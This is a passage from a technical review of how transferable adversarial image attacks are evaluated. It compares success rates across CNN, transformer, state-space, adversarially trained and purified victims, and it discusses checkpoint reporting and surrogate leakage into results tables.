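Under MI-FGSM, the success rate on Swin is almost twice the rate on ViT. The gap between transformers is wider for some other attacks. CDTP, which trains a separate network to produce perturbations, fooled Visformer 91.6% of the time and ViT 38.3%. Some transformers are no harder to fool than some CNNs. SIA, which cuts the image into blocks and transforms each one differently, succeeded 86.5% of the time on Visformer, 83.6% on Swin and 83.1% on Inception-v3, a CNN.

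When a panel includes only one transformer, the choice of transformer can also change which attack scores higher. On ViT, SIA scored 50.0% and the warping attack DeCoWA scored 59.8%. SIA scored higher than DeCoWA on the other three transformers, by 12.8 percentage points on PiT, 3.9 on Visformer and 8.0 on Swin.

Part of the explanation seems to be how closely a transformer follows a CNN's layout. A CNN usually works in stages, each with a coarser grid than the last. ViT and DeiT keep the same grid of patches throughout, while Swin merges neighbouring patches between stages and PiT pools them. LeViT and Visformer are hybrids that use convolutions early in the network and attention later.

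*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* (2024) tested nine attacks on nine transformers, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate. AWT, the paper's own method, adjusts the surrogate's weights during the attack.

| Victim | Grid of patches | MI | VMI | AWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B | Constant | 10.9% | 28.5% | 60.5% |
| ConViT | Constant | 11.5% | 27.4% | 57.3% |
| ViT-B/32 | Constant | 11.6% | 21.6% | 47.3% |
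| ViT-B/16 | Constant | 11.7% | 28.6% | 59.5% |
| CaiT-S | Constant | 12.3% | 29.4% | 61.6% |
| PiT-B | Coarser in stages | 15.5% | 33.3% | 63.5% |
| LeViT | Coarser in stages | 17.8% | 36.0% | 69.7% |
| Swin-S | Coarser in stages | 20.6% | 38.1% | 68.1% |
| Swin-T | Coarser in stages | 25.1% | 42.5% | 73.0% |

All nine attacks fooled each of the four networks with a shrinking grid more often than any of the five with a constant grid. Standard deviations over ten runs were below one point. Size may contribute, since Swin-T is smaller than Swin-S and easier to fool, but PiT-B was easier to fool than CaiT-S despite being larger. The two ViTs had almost the same rate under MI but differed by 12 points under AWT, so a weak attack can hide the effect of patch size.

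ConViT was among the hardest victims to fool even though its attention layers have a built-in preference for convolution-like behaviour, so resembling convolution does not always make a model easier to fool. *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024) also found ConViT hard to fool with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. PGD fooled ConViT-B 2.1% of the time, Visformer-S 5.8% and TNT-S 10.0%. TNT keeps a constant grid but was easier to fool than the hybrid Visformer, so the pattern in the table is only a tendency.

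Results from transformer surrogates help to rule out the possibility that attacks often succeed on LeViT, a hybrid, only because it is fragile. In *ViT-EnsembleAttack*, Cao, Lu and colleagues used I-FGSM to make adversarial images on an ensemble of ViT, PiT, DeiT and Visformer. These images fooled LeViT 48.6% of the time and three ordinary transformers, CaiT, TNT and ConViT, between 60.9% and 63.6% of the time. LeViT was easier to fool than CaiT and ConViT with images made on a CNN but harder with images made on transformers, as expected of a network between the two types.

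Other hybrids fit this pattern less well. In the same test, MobileViTv2, which also mixes convolution with attention, had a lower rate than any of the four ordinary CNNs. Mahmood and colleagues tested a hybrid of ResNet-50 and ViT on CIFAR-10. As a surrogate, it resembled a CNN more than the plain ViTs did. Its attacks transferred to ResNet-56 at a rate of 26.7%, compared with 13.0% to 18.6% for theirs. Attacks from ResNet-56 transferred to the hybrid only slightly more often than to ViT-B/16, at 9.7% against 9.0%.

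### Transfer from transformers to CNNs

Adversarial images transfer better from vision transformers to CNNs than from CNNs to vision transformers. In the 2021 table, images made on ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B/16 23.8% of the time, while images made on ViT-B/16 fooled ResNet-50 44.0% of the time. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports that every attack it compared did significantly worse from Inception-v3 to ViT-B/16 than the other way round.

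Dissimilarity alone cannot explain this. The gradient alignment $R$ of Demontis and colleagues is a cosine, so for a given picture it is the same whichever network is the surrogate. The imbalance must have another cause, such as the size of the victim's gradient, the distance to its decision boundary, or how much an attack overfits to its surrogate. For attacks with many steps, it may also come from the later steps, as the two attacks change the picture in different ways.

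Cao and colleagues found a modest gap in the reverse direction, from transformers to CNNs. With MI-FGSM and equal weights for their four transformer surrogates, the average rate was 73.6% on the four ordinary transformers and 63.6% on four ordinary CNNs. With plain I-FGSM, the rates were 58.6% and 36.1%. As with CNN surrogates, a better attack narrowed the gap.

Changes to the surrogate can narrow it further. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) altered how a ViT-B surrogate processes the image during the attack. The resulting adversarial images fooled six CNNs 84.3% of the time on average, about 33 percentage points more than those made with plain MI-FGSM.

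*Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Spatial Adversarial Alignment* (2025) trained a ViT-B surrogate to agree more closely with a ResNet-50. Combined with PatchOut, an attack for transformers, this training gave a gain of 45.0% on ResNet-50 and 42.0% on DenseNet-121. The DenseNet figure is the better evidence, because ResNet-50 had taken part in training the surrogate. The gain on Swin-B, a transformer, was 42.6%, so the training seems to have produced a better surrogate in general rather than closed a gap between architectures.

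### ConvNeXt and state-space models

ConvNeXt is a CNN that borrows design choices from transformers, including a first layer that cuts the image into patches. A state-space model also starts from patches, but it processes them in order and carries forward a compressed summary of the earlier ones, rather than comparing every pair as a transformer does. Vision Mamba does this in both directions, and MambaVision combines state-space layers with attention.

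*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) includes all three among its victims. It compares attacks that edit the image more freely than a 16/255 budget allows, including DiffAttack, which uses a diffusion model guided by a surrogate. An asterisk again marks white-box entries.

| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | Swin | MambaVision | ViT | DeiT | Vision Mamba |
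|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 78.9% | 97.6%* | 88.2% | 83.8% | 72.5% | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| Swin | 54.1% | 67.2% | 89.8%* | 65.5% | 58.1% | 63.9% | 56.8% |
| Vision Mamba | 51.0% | 49.7% | 57.1% | 52.7% | 62.7% | 63.4% | 88.9%* |

Adversarial images made on ConvNeXt fooled Swin more often than they fooled ResNet-50, even though ResNet-50 is the other CNN. Images made on Swin fooled ConvNeXt most often, followed by MambaVision. Images made on Vision Mamba fooled DeiT and ViT most often. Of the two state-space victims, MambaVision therefore behaved more like ConvNeXt and Swin, and Vision Mamba more like the plain transformers. Hwang and colleagues also clustered ConvNeXt-T with Swin-T. An author who adds ConvNeXt as a second CNN may in effect be adding a victim that behaves like Swin.

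The rows are not comparable because ConvNeXt's higher rates came with larger edits. These edits left the pictures less similar to the originals (0.63 on Song and colleagues' scale, compared with 0.75 for Swin and 0.76 for Vision Mamba).

MambaVision can also look like one of the easier victims or the hardest one, depending on the type of attack. Natural Color Fool, which changes colours in realistic ways, had its lowest success rate on MambaVision with each of the three surrogates. With Swin as the surrogate, it succeeded 21.1% of the time on MambaVision, compared with 45.7% on ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues included no state-space victims, so their 16/255 results don't show where these networks would rank under ordinary pixel perturbations.

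### Classifiers built on pre-trained encoders

Many current systems start from an encoder, a network that converts a picture into a list of numbers. CLIP's encoder learned to match pictures with their captions. DINO's encoder learned from unlabelled pictures by giving similar outputs for different views of the same picture. A developer can add a small classification layer to either encoder. With CLIP, the developer can also write a short text for each label and choose the label whose text best matches the picture.

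Neither Wang and colleagues nor Song and colleagues include such a classifier among their victims. The nearest evidence in the 2026 benchmark comes from an attack, DSVA, which trains a generator to make perturbations that disrupt the features of DINO and of MAE, an encoder that learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures. DSVA fooled VGG-16 90.3% of the time, Inception-v3 89.3%, ViT 56.3%, Swin 53.1% and PiT 36.5%. Perturbations aimed at encoders trained without labels can thus fool ordinary classifiers, including CNNs. But transfer often works better in one direction than the other, so we can't infer from these results how often adversarial images made on a ResNet-50 would fool a classifier built on DINO.

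These victims would test the effect of different training data and a different training goal, which most panels hold nearly constant. They also need a fuller description than a ResNet does. Two classifiers built on the same frozen encoder share almost all their weights, so they are hardly separate tests. If the attacker's surrogate also uses that encoder, the attack is close to white-box. For a CLIP classifier that works from label texts, the wording of those texts is part of the victim, because changing it can change the predictions.

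### Same name, different weights

A name such as ResNet-50 specifies only an architecture. The weights learned in training are stored in a separate file, or checkpoint, and popular architectures have several. Torchvision, PyTorch's image library, has two official sets of weights for many of its networks. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026), a study of how well networks handle unfamiliar data, describes the second set as more accurate on ImageNet, often because of a better training procedure, more varied alterations of the training images, or label smoothing, which trains a network to assign slightly less than full probability to the correct label.

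Wang and colleagues say that the updated ResNet weights are also more robust and recommend them for evaluation, but they don't report transfer rates for old and new weights side by side. White-box results from two studies show how much two networks called ResNet-50 can differ. With a budget of about 16/255, FGSM fooled the ResNet-50 of Mahmood and colleagues on 88.2% of the pictures it had classified correctly. In the 2026 benchmark, the figure was 49.2% of all pictures, and counting all pictures should, if anything, make the attack look stronger. The pictures differed too, but different weights are the most likely reason for a gap this large. The extra resistance is limited, since I-FGSM fooled the 2026 benchmark's network 99.6% of the time.

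The training recipe also affects how well a network works as a surrogate. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* compared surrogates trained in different ways, including with MixUp, which blends pairs of training pictures and their labels. In one set of tests, attack images made using a conventionally trained surrogate fooled VGG-16 28.7% of the time and DenseNet-121 42.7% of the time. With strong MixUp training, those rates fell to 11.5% and 12.0%. Blanking out part of each training picture, another common technique, barely changed the rate on VGG-16, which was 28.3%.

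PyTorch's newer recipe for ResNet-50 includes MixUp, so the recommended weights may well make a weaker surrogate. If a study uses ResNet-50 to generate all its adversarial images, switching to these weights could lower the attack success rate on every victim. The victims would then seem more robust even though they had not changed.

Published rates for the same pair of names do differ by this much. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (2025) also attacked a ViT and a Swin from a ResNet-50:

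| Attack | ViT, 2025 paper | ViT, 2026 benchmark | Swin, 2025 paper | Swin, 2026 benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI | 49.5% | 14.5% | 45.1% | 28.1% |
| VMI | 67.0% | 31.9% | 63.5% | 53.5% |
| GRA | 72.8% | 46.3% | 68.3% | 70.9% |
| PGN | 75.0% | 50.1% | 70.0% | 73.6% |

The four attacks rank in the same order in every column, but ViT is easier to attack than Swin for all four in the 2025 paper and harder for all four in the benchmark. A different surrogate checkpoint could explain part of the 35-point difference under MI, but it is less likely to explain the reversal between ViT and Swin. The reversal suggests that the two evaluations used different checkpoints for at least one of the victims, or processed the images differently. The finding that ViT is harder than Swin may therefore hold for particular weight files and not for the architectures.

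The clearest measured difference between two versions of one victim comes from the 2021 table. Adversarial images made on ViT-B/16 fooled the 224-pixel ViT-L/16 89.1% of the time and the 512-pixel version 39.6%. The larger input gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches instead of 196, so each patch covers a smaller part of the scene. Images made on ResNet-50 fooled the 512-pixel version slightly more often than the 224-pixel one (24.7% vs. 18.8%), so the 512-pixel version was not harder to fool in general. A paper that named the victim only as "ViT-L/16" could therefore have reported either high or low transfer between transformers, depending on which version it used.

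Accuracy on clean images can reveal an unstated change of weights. Mahmood and colleagues list their ResNet-50 at 74.5%, while Hwang and colleagues kept only networks between 79% and 83%, including a ResNet-50, so the two studies must have used different checkpoints.

A paper therefore needs to give the exact weight file for the surrogate and each victim, with the library version, input size, pre-processing and clean accuracy. The setting `weights="DEFAULT"`, which Wang and colleagues recommend, is not precise enough because it loads whichever weights the installed version of torchvision lists as the best available. To measure the effect of the training recipe, an author can test the same adversarial images on both official ResNet-50 checkpoints, with a third network as the surrogate.

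## Adversarially trained and purified victims

Two networks with the same architecture can differ far more than the two official ResNet-50 checkpoints do if only one was trained on adversarial images. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran the same attacks against an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one. LGV fooled the first on 90.1% of images and the second on 1.3%. Leaving adversarially trained victims out of a panel can make an attack look more dangerous than it is, but including too many can make nearly all attacks look alike.

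### PGD adversarial training

Ordinary training minimises a network's average loss on clean pictures. PGD adversarial training, which Madry and colleagues proposed in 2017, minimises the loss on the worst version of each picture within a perturbation budget:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\leq\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\delta$ for the change to picture $x$. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum the trainer's. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training approximates it:

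1. Start each picture in a batch from a random point within the budget.
2. Take several PGD steps that raise the loss of the network in its current state.
3. Update the weights so that the network gives these images their correct labels.
4. Attack the updated network afresh on the next batch.

Single-step adversarial training makes each adversarial image with one step along the loss gradient at the clean image, which leaves it open to gradient masking. PGD training takes several small steps, which can follow a curved loss surface. This makes masking much harder, so PGD training can do without the frozen networks used in ensemble adversarial training.

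The drawback is that, with seven attack steps, each update needs about eight gradient computations instead of one. Researchers have therefore developed versions that need less computation. *Defense That Attacks* uses "free" adversarial training, which repeats each batch four times and uses every gradient computation to update both the weights and the perturbation. The network labelled AT in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues comes from *Fast is Better than Free* (2020), whose method takes a single attack step from a random starting point. A paper that calls a victim "adversarially trained" therefore needs to name the procedure and the budget used in training.

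### RobustBench and the victims in RobustBlack

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended models by robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a model still classifies correctly after AutoAttack. AutoAttack is a fixed combination of strong attacks that needs no tuning and has full access to the model. When Djilani and colleagues chose their victims, the top three ImageNet models were a Swin-L (59.56%), a combination of a ConvNeXt V2 and a Swin-L (58.50%), and a ConvNeXt-L (58.48%). The ranking changes as researchers submit new models, so a study that picks victims from it should give the date.

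Djilani and colleagues used 5,000 ImageNet images and a perturbation budget of 4/255. They counted an attack as successful only when it changed the victim's prediction, so the victim's mistakes on clean images do not raise the success rates. Their first experiment compared the two ResNet-50s under 13 attacks. Nine were pure transfer attacks, and the other four query the victim. Square and SignFlip rely on queries alone, while BASES uses them to adjust the weights of several surrogates, and TREMBA uses them to guide a search narrowed by a generator trained on surrogates.

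The second experiment added SGM and tested all 14 attacks on nine robust victims with four kinds of defence. These are some of the success rates with ordinary surrogates:

| Victim | Rank | AutoAttack | MI-FGSM | LGV | BASES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 1 | 25.98% | 0.56% | 1.03% | 1.26% |
| ConvNeXt V2 with Swin-L | 2 | 25.48% | 2.03% | 2.57% | 4.77% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 3 | 25.95% | 0.49% | 1.07% | 1.16% |
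| Swin-B | 5 | 27.14% | 0.37% | 0.91% | 0.96% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 7 | 28.01% | 0.63% | 0.92% | 1.38% |
| ViT-S with convolutional first layers | 12 | 34.76% | 0.89% | 1.53% | 1.55% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 17 | 42.87% | 1.34% | 2.58% | 2.35% |
| ResNet-50 | 18 | 43.84% | 1.68% | 2.92% | 2.83% |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 50.53% | 1.28% | 2.27% | 2.36% |

The last three come from Salman et al. (2020) and use plain PGD adversarial training. Even against these, every pure transfer attack succeeded on fewer than 3% of pictures. Square, which needs no surrogate, fooled the same ResNet-50 on about 16% of pictures with up to 1,000 queries each, and AutoAttack fooled it on 44%. The robust ResNet-50 therefore has many weaknesses that adversarial images made on an ordinary surrogate don't exploit.

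In another comparison, LGV's success rate falls from 87.39% on an ordinary ResNet-50 to 2.17% on a robust ResNet-18. The fall from 90.1% to 1.3% is better evidence for the effect of training, because both victims in that comparison have the same architecture.

Attacks usually transfer less often to models ranked higher on RobustBench, but the second-ranked model is a clear exception. It mixes the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one, and it is easier to fool with MI-FGSM than any of the 2020 models. Djilani and colleagues suggest that adversarial images made with ordinary surrogates succeed because they exploit the ordinary network.

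### The effect of the smaller budget

Much of the older work on transfer used a budget of 16/255, four times as large. Djilani and colleagues repeated their comparison of the two ResNet-50s at that budget:

| Attack | Ordinary, 4/255 | Robust, 4/255 | Ordinary, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 57.8% | 1.5% | 88.8% | 10.5% |
| TI | 43.6% | 2.3% | 83.5% | 15.6% |
| Admix | 77.9% | 2.5% | 98.3% | 14.2% |
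| LGV | 90.1% | 1.3% | 99.7% | 15.2% |
| TREMBA | 89.6% | 3.6% | 99.8% | 32.7% |

Admix blends a small amount of another image into the input before computing the gradient. For these attacks, success rates on the robust network were 6 to 11 times as high with the larger budget, but the gap between the two networks remained very large. Running the attacks for five times as many steps added only a few percentage points.

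The budget therefore explains a small part of the contrast with the most striking older results. In 2019, TI combined with DI and run on four surrogates fooled Inc-v3ens3 84.8% of the time at 16/255. RobustBlack's version of TI also includes DI's resizing, and from a single surrogate it fooled the robust ResNet-50 15.6% of the time at 16/255 and 2.3% at 4/255. The budget accounts for roughly 13 of the about 82 points between 84.8% and 2.3%. The rest must come from differences in the number of surrogates, the images and the victims' training, which these figures can't separate.

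The old and new defences look much more alike under a weaker attack. MI-FGSM from one surrogate fooled Inc-v3ens3 15.1% of the time in 2017, not far above the 10.5% for the robust ResNet-50, so a low success rate for MI-FGSM is poor evidence that a defence will withstand a stronger attack.

Some differences between attacks that are hard to see at 4/255 are also clearer at 16/255. At this larger budget, TI ranks eighth of the nine pure transfer attacks on the ordinary ResNet-50 but first on the robust one, just ahead of LGV. Compared with DI alone, TI's blurring lowers the success rate by 11 points on the ordinary network and raises it by 3.5 on the robust one. In the wider test at 16/255, TI had the highest success rate of the ten pure transfer attacks on eight of the nine robust victims. The exception was again the combination that contains an ordinary network. This agrees with what Dong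 and colleagues found on the defences of 2017 and 2018, although the victims here had much stronger training.

### Robust surrogates

So far the surrogates have been ordinary networks. An attacker can also download a robust model from RobustBench and use it as the surrogate. Djilani and colleagues tried this with two Wide ResNet-101-2 networks, one ordinary and one robust, so that the architecture stayed the same. These are the rates for MI-FGSM at 4/255:

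| Victim | Ordinary surrogate | Robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 51.62% | 15.96% |
| Robust ResNet-18 | 0.98% | 12.44% |
| Robust ConvNeXt-L | 0.60% | 9.67% |
| ConvNeXt V2 with Swin-L | 2.00% | 7.59% |
| Robust Swin-L | 0.51% | 8.94% |

Robust surrogates raised the success rate by an average of 6.42 points across 11 attacks and the four robust victims, but lowered it by an average of 35 points against the ordinary ResNet-50.

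A gain of six points is substantial on a robust victim, since even AutoAttack, with full access, fools the Swin-L on only 25.98% of pictures. MI-FGSM achieves 2% of that rate from the ordinary surrogate and 34% from the robust one. Most of the apparent resistance to MI-FGSM in the first column therefore came from the mismatch between victim and surrogate. Djilani and colleagues found supporting evidence when they measured gradient alignment on 1,000 pictures. Robust victims were better aligned with robust surrogates than with ordinary ones, even across architectures.

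The choice of surrogate also changes how the victims rank. For eight of the 11 attacks, the combination of ConvNeXt V2 and Swin-L is the easiest of the four robust victims to fool when the attack uses ordinary surrogates and the hardest when it uses robust ones.

BASES improved the most against the Swin-L, from 1.26% to 12.55%. The surrogates used for the higher rate included a robust Swin-B trained with the same recipe as the victim. This resemblance was probably not the main reason for the gain, since BASES also reached 12.02% on the ConvNeXt-L and 11.95% on the ResNet-18. These are not pure transfer rates, because BASES queries the victim.

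LGV barely benefited from a robust surrogate, rising from 1.10% to 1.57% on the Swin-L. The attack retrains its surrogate at a high learning rate, and Djilani and colleagues found that this removed the robustness entirely, with AutoAttack fooling all ten retrained networks they checked on every image. By contrast, the Ghost attack, which only varies the strength of the skip connections at random, left its surrogates with an average robust accuracy of 51.5%. An author who starts from a robust surrogate should therefore measure its robustness again after any change the attack makes to it.

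### Does a robust surrogate help against ordinary victims?

*Defense That Attacks*, from December 2025, reached a different conclusion about ordinary victims. The study covers 36 architectures, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The main transfer test used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as victims, all in both versions. The attack was MIG, which combines momentum with integrated gradients, an average of the gradients at several brightness levels of the picture. The budget was 16/255, and the test set had 2,000 ImageNet pictures.

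The study reports accuracy after the attack, which mixes the effect of the attack with the victim's ordinary mistakes. Its full tables also give clean accuracy, so it is possible to work out how much of that accuracy the attack destroyed:

| Surrogates | Victims | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 78.3% | 32.9% | 58% |
| Ordinary | Robust | 64.3% | 48.1% | 25% |
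| Robust | Ordinary | 78.3% | 26.6% | 66% |
| Robust | Robust | 64.3% | 13.2% | 80% |

Images from robust surrogates reduce accuracy by about the same amount in both groups, 52 percentage points for ordinary victims and 51 for robust ones. Robust victims end up with much lower accuracy under attack, 13.2%, largely because their clean accuracy is lower. They still lose a larger share of their clean accuracy than ordinary victims do.

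The robust surrogate did better than its ordinary counterpart in 27 of 32 pairings with ordinary victims and in all 32 with robust victims. Three of the five exceptions paired closely related models: DenseNet-121 with DenseNet-201, EfficientNet-B0 with EfficientNet-B7, and ViT-Tiny with ViT-Base.

An average gain against ordinary victims seems to contradict the 35-point loss in RobustBlack, most likely because the surrogates' adversarial training differed in strength. *Defense That Attacks* trained its networks with a budget of only 2/255 and attacked at 16/255, while Djilani and colleagues took a highly robust surrogate from RobustBench and attacked at 4/255. They describe their results as complementary to those on mildly robust surrogates in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*. A little adversarial training may make an attack rely less on one network's peculiarities, while a lot may make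 it rely less on weaknesses that ordinary networks share. This remains a conjecture because neither study varied the training strength with everything else fixed.

*Defense That Attacks* offers a related explanation based on heat maps of an ostrich picture. The robust DenseNet-121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied on feather texture and background. Perturbations that disturb whole body parts should fool more networks, but a few example pictures can only illustrate this idea.

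In both studies, the result depends on the combination of surrogate training and victim training. The same attack can transfer to robust models at 12% under one combination and 1% under another. A paper should therefore state how both models were trained beside every rate, and preferably report all four combinations.

### The clean-error floor

A defended victim can also make attacks hard to tell apart. The 27 gradient-based attacks in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues fooled Inception-v3 at rates from 17.7% to 91.4%, but their rates on the adversarially trained network, AT, ranged only from 39.7% to 49.7%. Fourteen of the 27 had rates between 39.7% and 41.2% on AT, although their rates on Inception-v3 ranged from 17.7% to 52.1%. With 1,000 pictures, a rate near 40% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the AT results are almost no help in ranking these 14 attacks.

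Most of the 40% is probably not due to the attacks at all, since the benchmark's rates include the victim's mistakes on clean pictures. If the victim misclassifies a share $c$ of clean pictures, and the attack fools it on a share $p$ of the rest, the reported rate is

$$E = c + (1-c)\,p \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad p=\frac{E-c}{1-c}$$

This assumes that an attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one. No attack can then score below the clean error $c$.

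Wang and colleagues do not list AT's clean error beside their results, but the scores of the weakest attacks allow a rough estimate. The lowest rate on AT for any untargeted attack in the benchmark is 38.4%, from the generator-based attack ADA. The clean error can hardly be much higher than that, and it is probably not much lower, since dozens of weak attacks score about 40%. If $c$ is 38%, clean errors would make up 96% of I-FGSM's score on AT, 92% of the median score and 76% of the score of GRA, the best of the 27.

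On the pictures that AT gets right, I-FGSM would then succeed 2.7% of the time and GRA 18.9%. That is a sevenfold difference, although their unadjusted rates are only ten points apart. These estimates are sensitive to the floor, however. If $c$ were 34%, they would be 8.6% and 23.8%. Authors can remove the uncertainty by classifying the clean pictures with AT once and publishing the result.

AT also has little effect on which attack has the highest published average. The gap between the best and worst attack is 10 points on AT and 74 on Inception-v3, or 0.8 and 5.7 points when averaged over 13 columns. Adding a robust victim to a plain mean therefore raises every weak attack's score but has little effect on the ranking.

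Counting only images that the victim classifies correctly keeps clean errors from being counted as attack successes, but it creates a smaller problem. If each victim has its own set of images, a robust network with low clean accuracy is tested only on images that are easy for it. If all victims share the images that they all classify correctly, the least accurate victim largely determines the test set. Either choice is defensible if the paper also reports the clean errors and the number of images left.

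Despite its floor of 38%, AT can separate attacks that are strong enough to affect it. The two strongest attacks on it, DRA and OPS, score 70.8% and 60.9%, which means they succeed on about 53% and 37% of the pictures it would otherwise get right.

### Purified and smoothed victims

Adversarial training changes a network's weights. Purification instead puts a cleaning step $g$ in front of an existing classifier $f$, so that the victim is the combination $f(g(x))$. DiffPure's diffusion model starts from a mixture of the picture and random noise $\eta$:

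$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\eta$$

A smaller $\alpha_t$ means more noise, which is supposed to mask the perturbation. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, while too much erases details that the classifier needs.

NRP cleans the image in a single pass through a network trained to undo perturbations that distort another network's internal features. It takes far less computation than DiffPure, but may work less well on perturbations unlike those it was trained on.

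The vote in randomised smoothing approximates the label that the classifier is most likely to give under random noise:

$$h(x)=\arg\max_k\ \Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=k\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

If the winning label has probability $p_1$ above one half, no perturbation of Euclidean length below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_1)$ can change the predicted label, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. In practice, the defender estimates $p_1$ from many noisy copies of the image.

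This guarantee does not cover the usual transfer attack. With $\sigma=0.5$ on a scale from 0 to 1 and $p_1=0.99$, it covers perturbations up to a length of about 1.2. A 224 × 224 colour picture has 150,528 values, and changing each by 16/255 gives a perturbation of length $\sqrt{150528}\times 16/255\approx 24$. A high transfer rate on a smoothed victim therefore does not contradict its guarantee.

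The 2026 benchmark shows how differently these victims behave. The table gives the range over the 27 gradient-based attacks and, separately, the rate for OPS, which transforms the picture:

| Victim | Lowest of the 27 | Highest of the 27 | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 39.7% | 49.7% | 60.9% |
| Randomised smoothing | 26.2% | 43.5% | 69.4% |
| NRP | 42.3% | 81.6% | 92.5% |
| HGD | 5.9% | 86.7% | 98.1% |
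| DiffPure | 8.7% | 44.5% | 88.9% |

Smoothing probably has a clean-error floor too, since a classifier that sees only noisy images makes more mistakes. But a high minimum success rate does not always indicate such a floor. The lowest rate for a gradient-based attack on NRP is 42.3%, while the generator-based DSVA scored only 15.3%. NRP's clean error can therefore hardly be much above 15%, so even I-FGSM must be causing many additional errors.

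DiffPure looks robust against the 27 gradient-based attacks and weak against OPS. Zhao and colleagues had already concluded, in the 2025 version of *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, that DiffPure is vulnerable to transfer attacks despite its reputation for withstanding attackers with full access. The OPS result supports that conclusion. It also means that white-box tests can overstate a defence's robustness, perhaps because DiffPure's random noise and long chain of cleaning steps make useful gradients hard to compute. A transfer attack avoids that difficulty by computing its gradients on another network.

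A purified victim needs more description than an ordinary one, including which classifier sits behind the purifier and how much noise is added. The classifier matters because the attacker's surrogate may closely resemble it. DiffPure and randomized smoothing also produce random outputs, so the same adversarial image can fool the victim in one run but not in the next. Researchers should repeat the test with several random seeds and report the spread of results.

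### Whether to include defended victims

The best reason to include robust victims is to expose overstated claims. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time on ordinary networks and 1% of the time on an adversarially trained one may be important for ordinary networks, but it does not show that image classifiers in general are at risk. Djilani and colleagues consider adversarial training a highly effective baseline defence for systems that the public can query, and urge attack designers to test against it. In TransferBench, robust victims also stayed hard to attack even when the surrogates were related to them.

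The objection is that few deployed classifiers are known to be adversarially trained. Companies seldom disclose such details, so the true share could be higher, but lost accuracy gives them a clear reason to avoid adversarial training. The robust victims in *Defense That Attacks* were on average 14 points less accurate on clean pictures than their normally trained counterparts. Djilani and colleagues reply that very large models and extensive data augmentation now avoid this loss. That may persuade some companies to adopt adversarial training, but it does not show that they use it today. Purification also has a drawback, because a company using DiffPure would have to run a diffusion model on every picture. Excluding the surrogate, five of the 12 victims in the 2026 benchmark are defended, so an average over them is hard to justify as an estimate of the threat to deployed systems.

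Reporting defended victims separately addresses both points. The main average can cover ordinary networks, with adversarially trained victims in a second block and purified or smoothed ones in a third. The second block should list each victim's clean error, training budget, and AutoAttack rate at the budget of the transfer test, and should include results from at least one robust surrogate. Readers can use the first block to judge whether an attack threatens an undefended service, and a company considering adversarial training can use the second to see how much protection it would gain.

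## Keeping test victims out of attack development

Reporting defended victims separately doesn't help if the attack's designers have already worked with those victims. A held-out victim has to be new to the attack. It can't be a surrogate or contain one, and the designers can't have consulted it while choosing the method or its settings. A victim can lose this status in four ways:

| What happened | Likely effect on the results |
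|---|---|
| The study counts a surrogate as a victim | Every attack's mean rises, weak attacks gain most, and the gaps between attacks shrink |
| The victim is a defence built on a surrogate's network | Attacks that fit their surrogates closely look too strong |
| The designers tuned the attack on the victim | The new attack's lead over older ones is too large |
| Researchers have selected methods on the victim for years | Progress in the whole field looks too fast, even if each paper is careful |

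### Surrogates counted as victims

Suppose that $k$ of the $n$ columns in a results table belong to surrogates. If an attack averages $S$ on those columns and $H$ on the others, its mean over the whole table is

$$M=\frac{k}{n}\,S+\Big(1-\frac{k}{n}\Big)H \quad\Rightarrow\quad M-H=\frac{k}{n}\,(S-H)$$

In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, MI-FGSM's mean attack success rate of 38.3% includes 99.9% on its own surrogate, ResNet-50. Without ResNet-50, the mean is 33.1%.

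The error grows with the number of surrogates. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) reports results for images made on four networks together, and averages them over those four and the three defended networks of the Inception panel. MI-CT-FGSM, one of the attacks, averages 94.8% over all seven networks but 89.3% on the three that weren't surrogates. If every attack scores close to 100% on the four surrogates, a 10-point lead on the other three shrinks to 4.3 points in the published mean. Each of the defended networks has the same architecture as one of the surrogates.

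The 2026 benchmark has the same problem in its table of ensemble attacks. The base method attacks ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 together, and all four are also among the table's 13 columns. Of the other attacks, MBA uses several networks sampled around a retrained surrogate, AdaEA and SMER adjust the weight of each surrogate, SVRE reduces differences between the surrogates' gradients, and CWA targets weaknesses the surrogates share.

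| Attack | Published mean, 13 columns | Without the 4 surrogates | Also without NRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBA | 74.1% | 63.0% | 60.6% |
| AdaEA | 67.1% | 52.6% | 47.3% |
| Base method | 66.8% | 52.2% | 47.0% |
| SVRE | 66.2% | 51.4% | 46.0% |
| SMER | 65.3% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| CWA | 59.7% | 43.2% | 36.6% |
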